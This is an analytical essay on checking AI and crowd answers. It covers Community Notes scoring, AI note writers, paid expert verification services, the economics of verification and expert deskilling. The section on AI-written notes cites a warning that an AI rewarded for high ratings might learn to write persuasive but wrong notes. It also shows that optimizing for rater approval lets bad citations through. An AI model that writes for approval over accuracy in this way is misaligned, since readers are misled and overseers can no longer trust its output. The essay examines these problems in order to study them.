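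The standard threshold for helpful status has been an intercept of 0.40, so only the bridging note would pass, though X adjusts its rules often. The software also shrinks every score toward zero, and a note needs enough ratings to offset this. Suppose, for illustration, that the software multiplies each score by *n*/(*n* + 2.5), where *n* is the number of ratings. With an even mix of raters, the bridging note would score 0.33 after five ratings and reach 0.40 after ten. A note with slightly weaker support, at 0.42, would need 50 ratings to reach 0.40. According to X's documentation from March 2025, a note that qualifies must then wait at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in, and up to three hours if the software predicts that it will lose its status.

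Meta began with X's software and then changed it. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), the company's system measures helpfulness and consensus separately, then combines them into one score.

Bridging is a clever answer to partisanship, but it does little on questions that don't divide the political sides. Suppose somebody writes a note saying that the painkiller is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and 80 percent of raters on each side find it helpful. The note factor is zero, the intercept is 0.5, and the note passes. The formula then works like an ordinary vote, in which most of the voters don't know that the combination can harm the kidneys.

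### Most notes never appear

Mohammadi and colleagues counted 1.6 million notes on about a million posts in the system's first four years. Only 8.3 percent of the notes reached helpful status, and 87.7 percent remained in "needs more ratings". Only 13.55 percent of the posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. Donald Trump's post of his mugshot attracted 90 notes, none of which appeared. Meta's version started similarly, with more than 15,000 notes written and 6 percent published, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*.

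A low publication rate isn't necessarily a fault, because contributors also use notes to argue that a post needs no note. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, said that X never showed users 74 percent of accurate notes about the 2024 presidential election.

Notes that did appear took 26 hours on average, and X's deliberate wait accounts for at most three of those. In another study that Mohammadi and colleagues summarize, the average was 15 hours. By then a post had typically reached 80 percent of its audience, so even a fully convincing note would come too late for most readers.

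The notes seem to work on people who see them in time. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* states its finding in its title, and *Trust the crowd* found that a crowd's fact-checks lower people's confidence in misinformation as effectively as experts' do. The second effect is useful only if the crowd is right, since a mistaken note might be just as convincing.

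### Notes about health

*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on accuracy, drawn from 30,791 English-language notes on health. The median wait was 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict. 87.9 percent of the notes never received a verdict.

Wu and colleagues then took 634 notes that the crowd had rated helpful and had GPT-4.1 compare them with their sources. In 68 notes the source wasn't relevant, and in another 89 the note misrepresented it, so about a quarter of these notes, which X had shown to the public, failed this check. Two human experts reviewed the 89 and agreed on the errors. Some notes made claims that the source didn't support, some distorted it, and some drew conclusions that were too broad.

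The crowd made the opposite mistake as well, if it is a mistake. Of 634 notes that it had rated not helpful, 44 percent passed the same two tests. (Raters may have had other reasons to reject them, such as a post that was obviously a joke.)

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a much more favorable result from Allen and colleagues, who found that 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The two results are compatible, because a note can be true and still have a bad citation. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a post falsely claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart disease in 90 percent of vaccinated people. A note on the post cited a general page about heart disease that didn't mention vaccines, so a reader who followed the link would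 have found nothing to show that the claim was false.

That is a loss for lay users, because opening the source is one of the few checks they can do themselves. A note with a source is also 2.33 times as likely to achieve helpful status, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues cite. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that unbiased sources help most. If many raters reward a link without opening it, weak citations will get through. Wu and colleagues suspect that raters also mistake fluent writing for accuracy, though they didn't test this by varying the style.

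Crowds do better on the kinds of claims that journalists check. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared paid crowd workers with professional fact-checkers on statements from two fact-checking organizations, and the workers' average truthfulness scores rose along with the experts'. Mohammadi and colleagues also report substantial agreement between Community Notes contributors and professionals. But part of that agreement comes from contributors using the professionals' work. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that notes frequently rely on professional fact-checkers, with one note in 20 citing them explicitly and a higher share on sensitive topics. Many other notes cite research or health authorities, which also depend on experts' work.

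Technical questions are harder for a crowd because adding people helps only when the typical rater is more likely to be right than wrong, assuming raters judge independently and the majority decides.

| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Raters could easily be in the second row on the painkiller question, where the wrong answer is true of most people and sounds sensible. A bigger crowd would then be more likely to choose the wrong answer. Volunteers who know better might not see the post, and contributors are not a cross-section of users. *Trust the crowd* describes research finding that people who fact-check on X are mostly heavy users who follow partisan outlets.

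Some raters also act in bad faith. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the false post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. The reporters, who found at least 20 similar appeals, can't show that this one caused the change, but simulations make it plausible. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 artificial datasets and found that coordinated raters could suppress every helpful note of the kind they targeted while leaving other notes almost untouched. A company selling a dubious supplement could keep a correction in "needs more ratings" by getting enough customers to rate it unhelpful.

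### When AI writes the notes

Writing a note takes research, which AI can do in minutes. Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI systems should write notes alongside people, but that only people should rate them. They argued that the public's trust in notes depends on who rates them, not who writes them. They also warned that AI could write more notes than people had time to rate, and that an AI rewarded for high ratings might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes. Three of the nine authors worked for X, which admitted its first AI writer that September.

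Li and Bakker built their own AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters preferred the AI's notes. Its advantage was about ten percentage points among political moderates and shrank toward both extremes, especially on the right. The AI also did better on posts about health and medicine. Yet X displayed only 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones.

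The AI's notes had arrived late because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the formula holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. These scores still reflect raters' opinions, and the researchers didn't check whether the notes on medicine were correct.

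The shortage of raters became obvious with a different arrangement, the collaborative notes that X introduced in February 2026. X's chatbot Grok drafts each note, then revises it as contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written by early May. Here is how they compared with other notes from the same period.

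| | Collaborative | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved helpful status | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |

The revisions made the notes better, so poor feedback doesn't explain the result. But X treats each revision as a new note that has to collect new ratings, and only 41 percent of people who rated the first version came back for the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next. The comparison isn't quite fair to collaborative notes, since three-quarters of the posts they covered had attracted no other kind of note and may have been harder or less popular.

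Miller and colleagues describe a more successful attempt. All six work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, and they built the largest of the AI writers, called the Community Writer. They treat raters' attention as the scarce resource. A note effectively needs ten ratings to achieve helpful status, and more than half of the notes stuck in "needs more ratings" have fewer. The Community Writer therefore tries to avoid bothering raters with notes that will fail:

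- one model predicts which posts could get a helpful note, and drops the rest;
- two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and write drafts;
- several filters reject weak drafts, for example by comparing screenshots of the post and the source;
- another model watches the first ratings come in and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three.

The Community Writer screens posts on a large scale. Over four weeks in June 2026, the broadest feed that X supplies to AI writers contained about 683,000 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for 77,000 of them and submitted notes on 9,000, and 946 posts ended up with a helpful note. Across all feeds, it produced 52 percent of X's helpful notes, while its notes received 22 percent of the ratings. That is nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined.

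X also limits how much any AI writer can submit. A writer with a net success rate of 10 percent may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent may publish 500. Since the first AI writer arrived, the number of helpful notes that X shows each day has grown by 86 percent. That figure compares two months a year apart, so other changes at X could have contributed. But 42 percent of posts with a helpful note had only AI-written ones, which suggests that much of the growth came from posts that people weren't covering. Another 30 percent had only human-written ones, so people still contribute a good deal.

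So careful screening can get much more out of the same raters, but it selects for their approval. The Community Writer's models learned from what raters had found helpful in the past, and Miller and colleagues measured success by whether raters found the new notes helpful, without having anyone check the notes' accuracy. If raters miss a bad citation in a quarter of health notes, training an AI on their votes does little to discourage bad citations. Wu and colleagues show that AI can do better with a different goal. When OpenAI's o3 model searched for its own sources, 94 percent of its notes passed the tests for relevance and correctness, compared with 75 percent of the helpful human notes on the same posts. An AI graded the notes and may have favored o3's, but human annotators also preferred o3's note in 87 of 100 pairs.

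### Why a private answer is different

Raters are unpaid, but they spend a surprising amount of time for each helpful note. In De and colleagues' data, the average human-written note had about 76 raters and 9 percent of such notes were rated helpful, which means 840 ratings for each helpful note. For AI-written notes the figure is 235. If a rating takes 30 seconds, volunteers spend seven hours for each helpful human-written note and two hours for each helpful AI-written one, whereas a pharmacist needs ten minutes to check an answer.

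Two hours is reasonable for a post that a million people will see, but not for the reply to the woman with the bad back, which only she will read. The Community Writer drops posts with too few viewers to collect ten ratings, and her private chat has only one. To get more ratings, someone would have to show strangers her conversation, including the names of her medicines. She would also have to wait for their verdict, and she wants to take the tablet tonight.

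Chatbot users as a group couldn't easily do the checking either. Every day, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health, and collecting ten ratings for one answer to each of them would take 400 million ratings a day. Each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have to rate an answer to a stranger's medical question every three days. At 30 seconds a rating, that is 3.3 million hours a day, half the time pharmacists would need to spend ten minutes checking each answer. Most of the raters also couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

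Some chatbot answers are public. People on X often ask Grok in a reply whether a post is true, and X uses these questions to find posts that may need a Community Note. Grok's answers are also posts, and X lets contributors leave notes on any post, so volunteers can correct Grok publicly. But the studies of Community Notes cover posts in general and don't measure how well notes correct a chatbot.

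To check private answers, a crowd would have to work on something that many users share. A company could publish its chatbot's answers to common questions without anyone's personal details, invite notes on them, and show a successful note to everyone who gets a similar answer. Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes on new posts, though matching is difficult. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that only 135 of 186 notes matched to new posts actually applied to them. The company could also use the ratings to train the chatbot, as Li and colleagues propose for AI note writers. The ratings, including any mistakes that raters commonly make, would then influence millions of private answers.

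Public notes could also be seen as more legitimate, since many people distrust a company's own fact-checkers and anyone can inspect X's ratings and software. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* found that people trusted notes more than warning flags. But the notes explained what was wrong and the flags didn't, so this is better evidence that explanations build trust than that volunteers do. On medicines, people might well trust a note signed by a pharmacist more than one from an anonymous crowd.

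### Counting experts' votes for more

A company could let everyone vote but give experts more weight. If raters judge independently and a rater is right with probability *p*, the best weight for that rater's vote is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A pharmacist who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a lay rater who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so the pharmacist's vote counts as much as about five lay votes. If eight of ten lay raters disagree with her, they still outvote her and the other two. A lay rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, because that rater's vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

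Setting these weights requires knowing how accurate each rater is on the question at hand. The points that X gives its raters don't show this, because they measure agreement with the crowd. A rater's accuracy can also differ by subject, so someone who is very good at spotting old photographs passed off as new may know nothing about kidneys.

It would be simpler to keep the two kinds of judgment separate. Wu and colleagues check first whether a note's source is relevant, then whether the note represents the source correctly, and only then whether readers would find the note helpful. They use AI for every stage, but a company could have pharmacists decide whether a note about medicines is correct and volunteers judge whether it is clear and useful. The company would have to check the pharmacists' licences, and it would be better to do this privately than to publish their names. Mohammadi and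 colleagues cite research in which X's contributors wrote more often and more neutrally once X began hiding their identities.

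## What do paid verification services deliver?

Users who want a professional to check an AI answer quickly and privately can try to pay for it. JustAnswer, an American company, connects paying customers online with doctors, lawyers, mechanics and vets. In *New free service ensures AI answers are vetted by verified human experts* (2024), the company announced that people could also ask these experts to rate the accuracy of AI answers. It cited a survey of more than 500 American ChatGPT users, in which 79 percent had used ChatGPT for the kind of question that professionals handle, but only half trusted the answers.

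JustAnswer now sells such checks under the name Pearl. Pearl's *AI Verified by Human Expertise, Delivered at Scale* offers customers an AI answer alone, an AI answer that an expert then verifies, or a verified answer followed by a live chat with the expert. Pearl says that it has over 12,000 experts and that verification takes less than three minutes on average.

### From request to verdict

According to Pearl, a check begins when the AI writes an answer and marks it as one an expert can verify. Software then sends the entire conversation to JustAnswer's marketplace as a new question, where an expert reviews it. Sending all of it makes sense because a later answer may depend on an earlier mistake.

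The routing software weighs experts' credentials against their speed and adjusts based on customer reactions. If customers are pleased with slower experts who have better credentials on one type of question, the software sends those experts more questions of that type. Experts who fall in the ranking get coaching or extra AI tools.

On its product page, Pearl says that the AI's answer appears at once and is verified afterwards, but in *Conversation modes*, a guide for software developers, it says that experts review the answer before the user gets it. In the first case, the woman with the bad back could swallow the tablet before anyone has looked at the advice. In another guide, Pearl warns that the wait depends on how complex the answer is and which experts are free.

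In three minutes, an expert reading 240 words a minute could read 720 words, which is enough for the chatbot's reply but not for the 1,200-word hospital page it links to. If the three minutes include finding an expert, the expert has even less time to read. A good pharmacist might still spot a dangerous dose, but she would hardly have time to ask the woman about her kidneys, wait for a reply and think about it, so the live chat suits this kind of question better.

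Even at three minutes per check, Pearl's experts could cover only a small part of the demand. If all 12,000 worked six hours a day, they could check 1.44 million answers, enough for one answer each for 3.6 percent of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health. The actual share would be lower because many of the experts are mechanics, vets or lawyers. Pearl also gives no catch rate or false-correction rate, so a buyer can't work out what a check is worth.

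### When the customer is an AI agent

Pearl also sells its experts' time to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent can contact an expert just as it would use a search engine or a calculator. Pearl recommends this for medical, legal and tax questions where the model may have low confidence, or when the AI detects that a question is beyond its abilities. This is a paid form of deferral, and it still misses the errors that a model makes with confidence.

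Humwork, a start-up with two founders, sells something similar. In *Humwork*, a profile on the website of their investor, Y Combinator, the founders claim that an agent can reach a suitable expert in under 30 seconds. The expert talks to the agent and never to the user. In the founders' main example, a programming agent keeps failing to fix the same bug, and an experienced engineer finds the cause in a few minutes.

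Having an AI agent consult the expert for the user could use experts' time well, because the agent can supply the background and do the follow-up work. With code, the user can also quickly see whether the program runs afterwards. The arrangement is riskier for advice about medicines, because the agent might leave out a fact when it asks its question or garble the pharmacist's reply, and neither the pharmacist nor the user would be able to notice.

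### What the customer pays

In January 2026 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sued JustAnswer and its chief executive over the company's billing. The FTC doesn't accuse the experts of giving bad answers. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that JustAnswer invited people to join for $1 or $5, then immediately charged them for a monthly subscription as well. The subscription has ranged from $28 to $125, and by November 2025 JustAnswer was quoting new customers $65.

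According to the FTC, more than 679,000 people complained to JustAnswer between February 2020 and July 2024 that they hadn't known they were signing up for a recurring membership. Nearly all customers arrived through a search advertisement. The company sometimes put the monthly fee halfway down the page, and fewer than half of those who signed up scrolled down at all. JustAnswer rejects the accusation, and its spokesman told NPR that it publishes its prices upfront and makes cancelling simple (Michigan Public, *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'*, 2026).

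A subscription is poor value for someone who needs only one check. The first month costs $70, including a $5 joining fee, so a single question costs $70, while ten questions that month cost $7 each.

### Buying a check you can't judge

Buyers can see the price of a check, but its quality is much harder to judge because expert advice is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Buyers need the check because they lack the expertise to judge the AI's answer, and they would need the same expertise to judge the check. For example, a woman who takes a painkiller that a pharmacist approved and feels fine doesn't know whether the pharmacist was careful or lucky.

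Customer ratings are a poor guide to answer quality. For *You Get What You Pay for on Health Care Question and Answer*, Ameri, Keeling and Salehnejad (2020) collected 900 health questions and their answers in 2014 from nine websites, including JustAnswer. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which site each came from. Voting and the sites' reputation systems had no measurable association with the physicians' scores.

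Other things being equal, answers from experts scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale, and paid answers scored about 0.4 higher. The highest-scoring group of answers averaged 4.66 and came from experts answering well-written questions on sites without advertising. This is independent evidence that paying an expert tends to get a better answer than asking a volunteer or a stranger.

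It is less clear how far this applies to Pearl, because the experts in 2014 wrote their own answers and didn't check an AI's. Ameri and colleagues also compared only nine sites, which differed in many ways, so they can't show that payment caused the improvement. All the features together explained 26 percent of the variation in quality.

### Paid by the item

People who answer questions on JustAnswer are independent contractors who receive a variable fee per question, according to Onerep (2026), a company that sells privacy services. According to a blog post, *Investigating justanswer.com*, new experts receive 20 percent of what the user pays, and their share rises to 50 percent if their ratings are consistently high. Neither source is strong, but paying per item is common in online work, and its effect is easy to calculate.

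Suppose a pharmacist earns $5 for each AI answer she checks. If she takes ten minutes per answer and catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, she makes $30 an hour. If she skims for three minutes and catches 30 percent, she makes $100 an hour. When 2 percent of answers are wrong, skimming misses six more errors per 1,000 checks, but the other 994 customers get the same result sooner. Her ratings might go up, and a bonus for high ratings would then reward her for being quick and agreeable rather than for catching errors.

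Paying reviewers by the hour would remove the reward for skimming, though the company would have to worry about slow workers. Licensing gives a pharmacist something to lose, since a regulator can discipline her but not an anonymous rater. But it deters careless checking only if somebody discovers a mistake and connects it to her.

Re-checking a random sample of a pharmacist's work is a slow way to assess her when errors are rare. About 12 of 600 answers are wrong, so a second expert who re-checked one in 20 would usually find at most one of them. The company learns much more if it plants 30 answers it knows to be wrong. A careful pharmacist should catch about 18 of them and a skimmer about nine. With a pass mark of 14, roughly one careful pharmacist in 20 would fail by bad luck and one skimmer in 25 would pass. The planted answers must look like real ones, and some must leave out important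 information, or the pharmacist will learn to spot them.

If the company published those catch rates, buyers would have a better guide than star ratings. It has little reason to do so while its competitors advertise speed.

### When a professional takes responsibility

Some paid services only give an opinion on an AI's answer. In others, a professional takes on the user as a patient or client. In an AI-first clinic, for example, software questions the patient and drafts a plan, and a licensed clinician can then sign a prescription, as physicians do in the first stage of Nolla's pilot in Utah. The signature has legal force, and the clinician is accountable for it.

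Two free legal services show what such a commitment can include. In both, lawyers write the answers without an AI draft. Under ABA Free Legal Answers' *Attorney Agreement*, a volunteer lawyer in the United States enters a lawyer–client relationship that covers one question and ends once the lawyer has answered it. That limit probably makes volunteering more attractive, since a lawyer can help briefly without taking on a long case.

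Under Justice Connect's *Lawyer Agreement*, the Australian non-profit's professional indemnity insurance covers lawyers who answer questions for it. The lawyers must give advice that applies where the problem arose and tell the client about any deadline for going to court. A tenant who asks whether her landlord owes her money may not know that a deadline exists, so the lawyer must mention it even if she doesn't ask.

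Price is therefore a poor guide to whether an expert takes responsibility for the user. A user who pays $65 a month can get an opinion within minutes, but a free service can give her a lawyer who owes her a duty. The free services depend on donated time, however, and can't promise an answer in three minutes. For an urgent question, such as whether to take a tablet tonight, a fast opinion from someone with no further duty may be more useful than a thorough one later in the week.

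### The verification budget

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a general account of which tasks get an expert's attention. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, though much of their argument applies to chatbots too.) They expect AI to make work cheap to produce while checking remains expensive, because it uses people's time and experience. For each task, they write the cost of checking as

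cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the truth about the outcome to emerge, and *S* is the expert's experience. They compare this cost with a verification budget, *B*, which is the most that anyone will pay for safety on that task. If the cost is below *B*, an expert checks the work. If it is above *B* and the AI is cheap, the task goes ahead without a check.

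The *t* belongs in the formula because a tax adviser is responsible for a return during the three years it might take an auditor to find a mistake, even though she isn't working on it then. Catalini and colleagues treat her fee as payment for carrying that risk as well as for the minutes she spends reading.

More experienced experts work faster but can still cost more per check. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much, so a check that takes her half the time costs 41 percent more. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the best experts to work where mistakes are expensive and someone is legally liable for them, such as in medicine and finance. Elsewhere, they expect experts to check only a sample of answers, or none at all.

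This is a theory, and its authors didn't estimate the wages, delays or budgets from data. The formula also leaves out how good the check is. A user deciding whether to pay needs to know that, and the sum is short. A check is worth buying if

chance of error × catch rate × cost of the mistake > price of the check

If a check costs $15 and catches 60 percent of wrong answers, it pays for itself on a question where a mistake would cost $100 only if the answer has more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong. If a mistake would cost $10,000, that threshold drops to 0.25 percent. The table also shows the results if the expert turns 3 percent of right answers into wrong ones.

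| Cost of the mistake | Break-even error rate if she spoils nothing | If a spoiled answer costs $100 | If a spoiled answer costs as much as the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| $10,000 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 5.0% |

When a mistake could do serious harm, the harm from the pharmacist's false corrections matters far more than her $15 fee. If the worst they do is send healthy people to buy a different painkiller, her review is worth the fee for almost any serious question. But if they are as dangerous as the errors she catches, the review isn't worth buying for a user whose chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time, however high the stakes.

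A single question on a new subscription costs $70, so a check is never worth buying when a mistake would cost $100. Even if the answer were certainly wrong, the check would save only $60 on average.

### What responsibility would cost

The $15 in these sums pays only for the check. The pharmacist would have to charge much more if she also compensated users for errors she missed. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time on questions where a mistake costs $10,000, and a careful check reduces that to 0.8 percent. Ignoring false corrections, she would pay out an average of $80 per check, so a service that covered these losses in full would have to charge about $95.

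On average, the user comes out $105 ahead with either check, because the $15 one averts $120 of expected harm and the $95 one removes all $200. The $95 check also protects her from a ruinous loss, as insurance does, and gives the pharmacist a reason not to skim. Skimming would raise the pharmacist's expected payouts from $80 to $140 a check, much more than she could gain by working faster.

Insurance weakens that incentive again if the insurer covers the loss and the expert's premium stays the same. An insurer can restore it by charging more to experts who do badly on tests with planted errors, and it has good reason to run these tests because it bears the losses. Catalini and colleagues think that companies will increasingly sell AI work with this kind of guarantee, which they call liability as a service. They also warn that only a few firms may have enough capital to offer it.

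Liability can also make the advice worse by encouraging needless caution. The pharmacist may have to pay if she approves an answer that does harm, but she is unlikely to be sued for writing "ask your doctor first" on a good one. The more she stands to lose, the more often she will write it. A user who pays $95 to be told to see a doctor gets very little for her money, so the same planted tests should include plenty of right answers to measure how often this happens.

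The company that runs a chatbot may skip checks that would benefit society. If a $15 check averts $120 of harm, but the company expects to pay for only 5 percent of the harm its answers cause, the check saves the company $6, which is less than it costs. The company would have to bear more than 12.5 percent of the harm for the check to save it money. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules, compulsory insurance and records that auditors can inspect, so that companies bear more of the cost. Without these measures, they expect a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell careful services from careless ones and the cheap ones win the customers.

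### Who goes without

Ameri and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2 percent of people who look for health information pay for it. If 2 percent of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day paid to have an answer checked, that would be 800,000 people, leaving 39.2 million with unchecked answers. Most people with little money would go without a check, even though a $500 mistake about a lease or a benefit claim hurts them more.

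People with low literacy may get less for their money from paid verification. Ameri and colleagues found that better questions got better answers even from paid experts, and they worry that these users will ask less clearly, receive worse advice and have more trouble spotting its flaws. Paid checks also miss people who don't suspect a problem, as do free checks that users have to request.

Selling checks one by one also uses experts inefficiently. If buyers' answers are wrong as often as everyone else's, 800,000 purchased checks would cover 16,000 wrong answers at an error rate of 2 percent. The same number of checks would cover about 254,000 wrong answers if they went to answers flagged by the screen from the earlier example. Buyers know when a question is important to them, so their wrong answers may be more important to check, but they would have to be about sixteen times as important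 on average to make up the difference.

Someone other than the individual user would have to pay for the second arrangement. At $15 an answer, checking one a day for each of the 40 million askers would cost $219 billion a year. Checking only the 5 percent that the screen flags would cost about $11 billion, or around $9 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. An audit of 3,000 random answers would cost $45,000, and its result would be useful to all of those users.

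Ameri and colleagues make a similar case for free websites that pay experts from advertising, data sales or government subsidies. In their data, sites with advertising did worse overall, but expert-written answers on those sites were still better than average. Selling data about people's health questions seems a bad way to raise the money, and advertising creates a conflict of interest if the advertiser makes the painkiller in question.

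A chatbot company that pays for the checks could also choose lenient checkers, or drop those who find too many problems. Public funding would avoid this, as would a levy on the companies if an independent body spent the money. Catalini and colleagues also support public funding because a company that discovers a dangerous kind of error pays the whole cost of the discovery, even though it could help every other company avoid the error. The company therefore has a motive to keep the finding secret. They propose publicly funded test sets, shared records of failures and standard formats for audits.

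Screening and audits would not replace a pharmacist who considers one patient's kidney function. It would make sense to fund screening and audits collectively and to offer a free personal check when an answer is flagged. People could still buy more checks, preferably from a service that publishes the share of errors it catches.

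## Will there be enough experts to do the checking?

Every plan to fund the checking of AI answers assumes that there will be people able to do it. A pharmacist learns to notice a missing warning about kidneys by handling thousands of ordinary questions. If chatbots answer those questions, trainees get less practice and employers may hire fewer trainees. Some years later, fewer people can recognize a bad answer, so checking gets weaker even if nobody has cut its budget.

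Catalini and colleagues use the term Missing Junior Loop for the loss of the junior work that trains future experts. Their argument about this loss fails if people can learn the same skills another way. They also describe a Codifier's Curse, in which senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. A pharmacist who writes grading criteria for a chatbot does this on a small scale.

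### A stock of skill that shrinks

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turn the worry into bookkeeping. Next year's capacity is what survives of this year's, plus what practice and training add:

next year's capacity = *q* × this year's capacity + *u*

Capacity here means how well people detect a particular kind of error without their usual checking software. *q* is the share of that capacity that survives, and *u* is the new skill that has become usable. *q* falls when trained staff leave, and *u* rises when experienced people are hired.

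To measure capacity, Gan and Gan use an index from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-correction rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The pharmacist from the earlier examples catches 60 percent of wrong answers and spoils 3 percent of right ones, so her *d*′ is 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13, and its square is 4.55. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people without specialist training score 0.25 on the squared scale, so her expertise accounts for the remaining 4.30.

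We call that 100 units and assume that a team of such pharmacists loses 10 percent of its capacity each year. If practice and training add 10 units a year, capacity stays at 100. The table shows what happens if they add only 4 units or none, with the false-correction rate held at 3 percent.

| Year | Capacity, 4 units added a year | Catch rate | Capacity, nothing added | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
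| 0 | 100 | 60% | 100 | 60% |
| 1 | 94 | 58% | 90 | 56% |
| 2 | 89 | 55% | 81 | 52% |
| 3 | 84 | 53% | 73 | 48% |
| 4 | 79 | 51% | 66 | 45% |
| 5 | 75 | 50% | 59 | 42% |

An employer could easily overlook the slower decline. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 wrong and 100 right answers measures *d*′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The five-year fall from 60 to 50 percent changes *d*′ by only 0.26, or about one standard error.

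Recovery is slow too. If the team resumes adding 10 units a year after year five, it reaches only 85 units by year ten. New training may also take years to become useful. If training takes four years and the team loses 10 percent a year in the meantime, a team that must never drop below 100 units has to start with 137 (100 ÷ 0.9³), because retraining people once a problem appears can't fill the gap in time.

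### When better tools make skill worth less

In Gan and Gan's model, the expert and her software both provide evidence of whether an answer is wrong. The better the software, the less her skill usually adds, so an employer has less reason to pay for practice. They simulated organizations with three grades of software. With the weakest software, the organization keeps all its routine practice and catches 86.8 percent of errors. When that software first fails, its people still catch 75 percent. With the strongest software, the organization keeps no practice and catches 99.3 percent of errors, but its people catch only 21.5 percent when the software fails.

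That employer is acting sensibly, because over a long period that includes software failures, the organization with the strongest software misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for the one with the weakest. But these simulated organizations pay for all the harm they cause. With the middle grade of software, an organization that pays for only 30 percent of the harm keeps so little skill that its people catch 23 percent of errors when the software fails, instead of 50 percent.

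Better software can make skill more or less valuable. In the model, it always makes skill less valuable if reviewers wrongly reject more than about 2.3 percent of right answers, and the pharmacist is just above that line at 3 percent. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, skill and software can make each other more valuable, but only while together they catch fewer than half of the errors. Reviewers then rarely have enough evidence to reject an answer, so a little more from one source makes the other more useful. Once the software catches half of the errors without specialist help, improving it lowers the value of skill again.

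In the model, the two sources of evidence simply add up. But a tool that finds an obscure blood test result might help a good pharmacist far more than a novice, and then the conclusion may not hold. An employer can test whether the software improves skilled people's scores more than beginners'.

A pharmacist's unaided skill matters even when the software is running. The software may have no data on a new drug, or it may miss the same kidney problems that the chatbot misses. The second failure is worse, because nobody knows that the pharmacist is working without help.

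### Do experts lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centers introduced AI software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. According to Zhou's (2025) critical summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

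The study didn't randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" groups, and Zhou warns that differences between them could explain some of the drop. The later group contained more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, but that difference should have made the drop smaller. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, so they may have hurried. They still found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers.

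In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when software reliably handles one. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

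A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before the period with AI, 26.7 percent during it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent, but the rates before and after were about the same after adjusting for which doctor did each examination.

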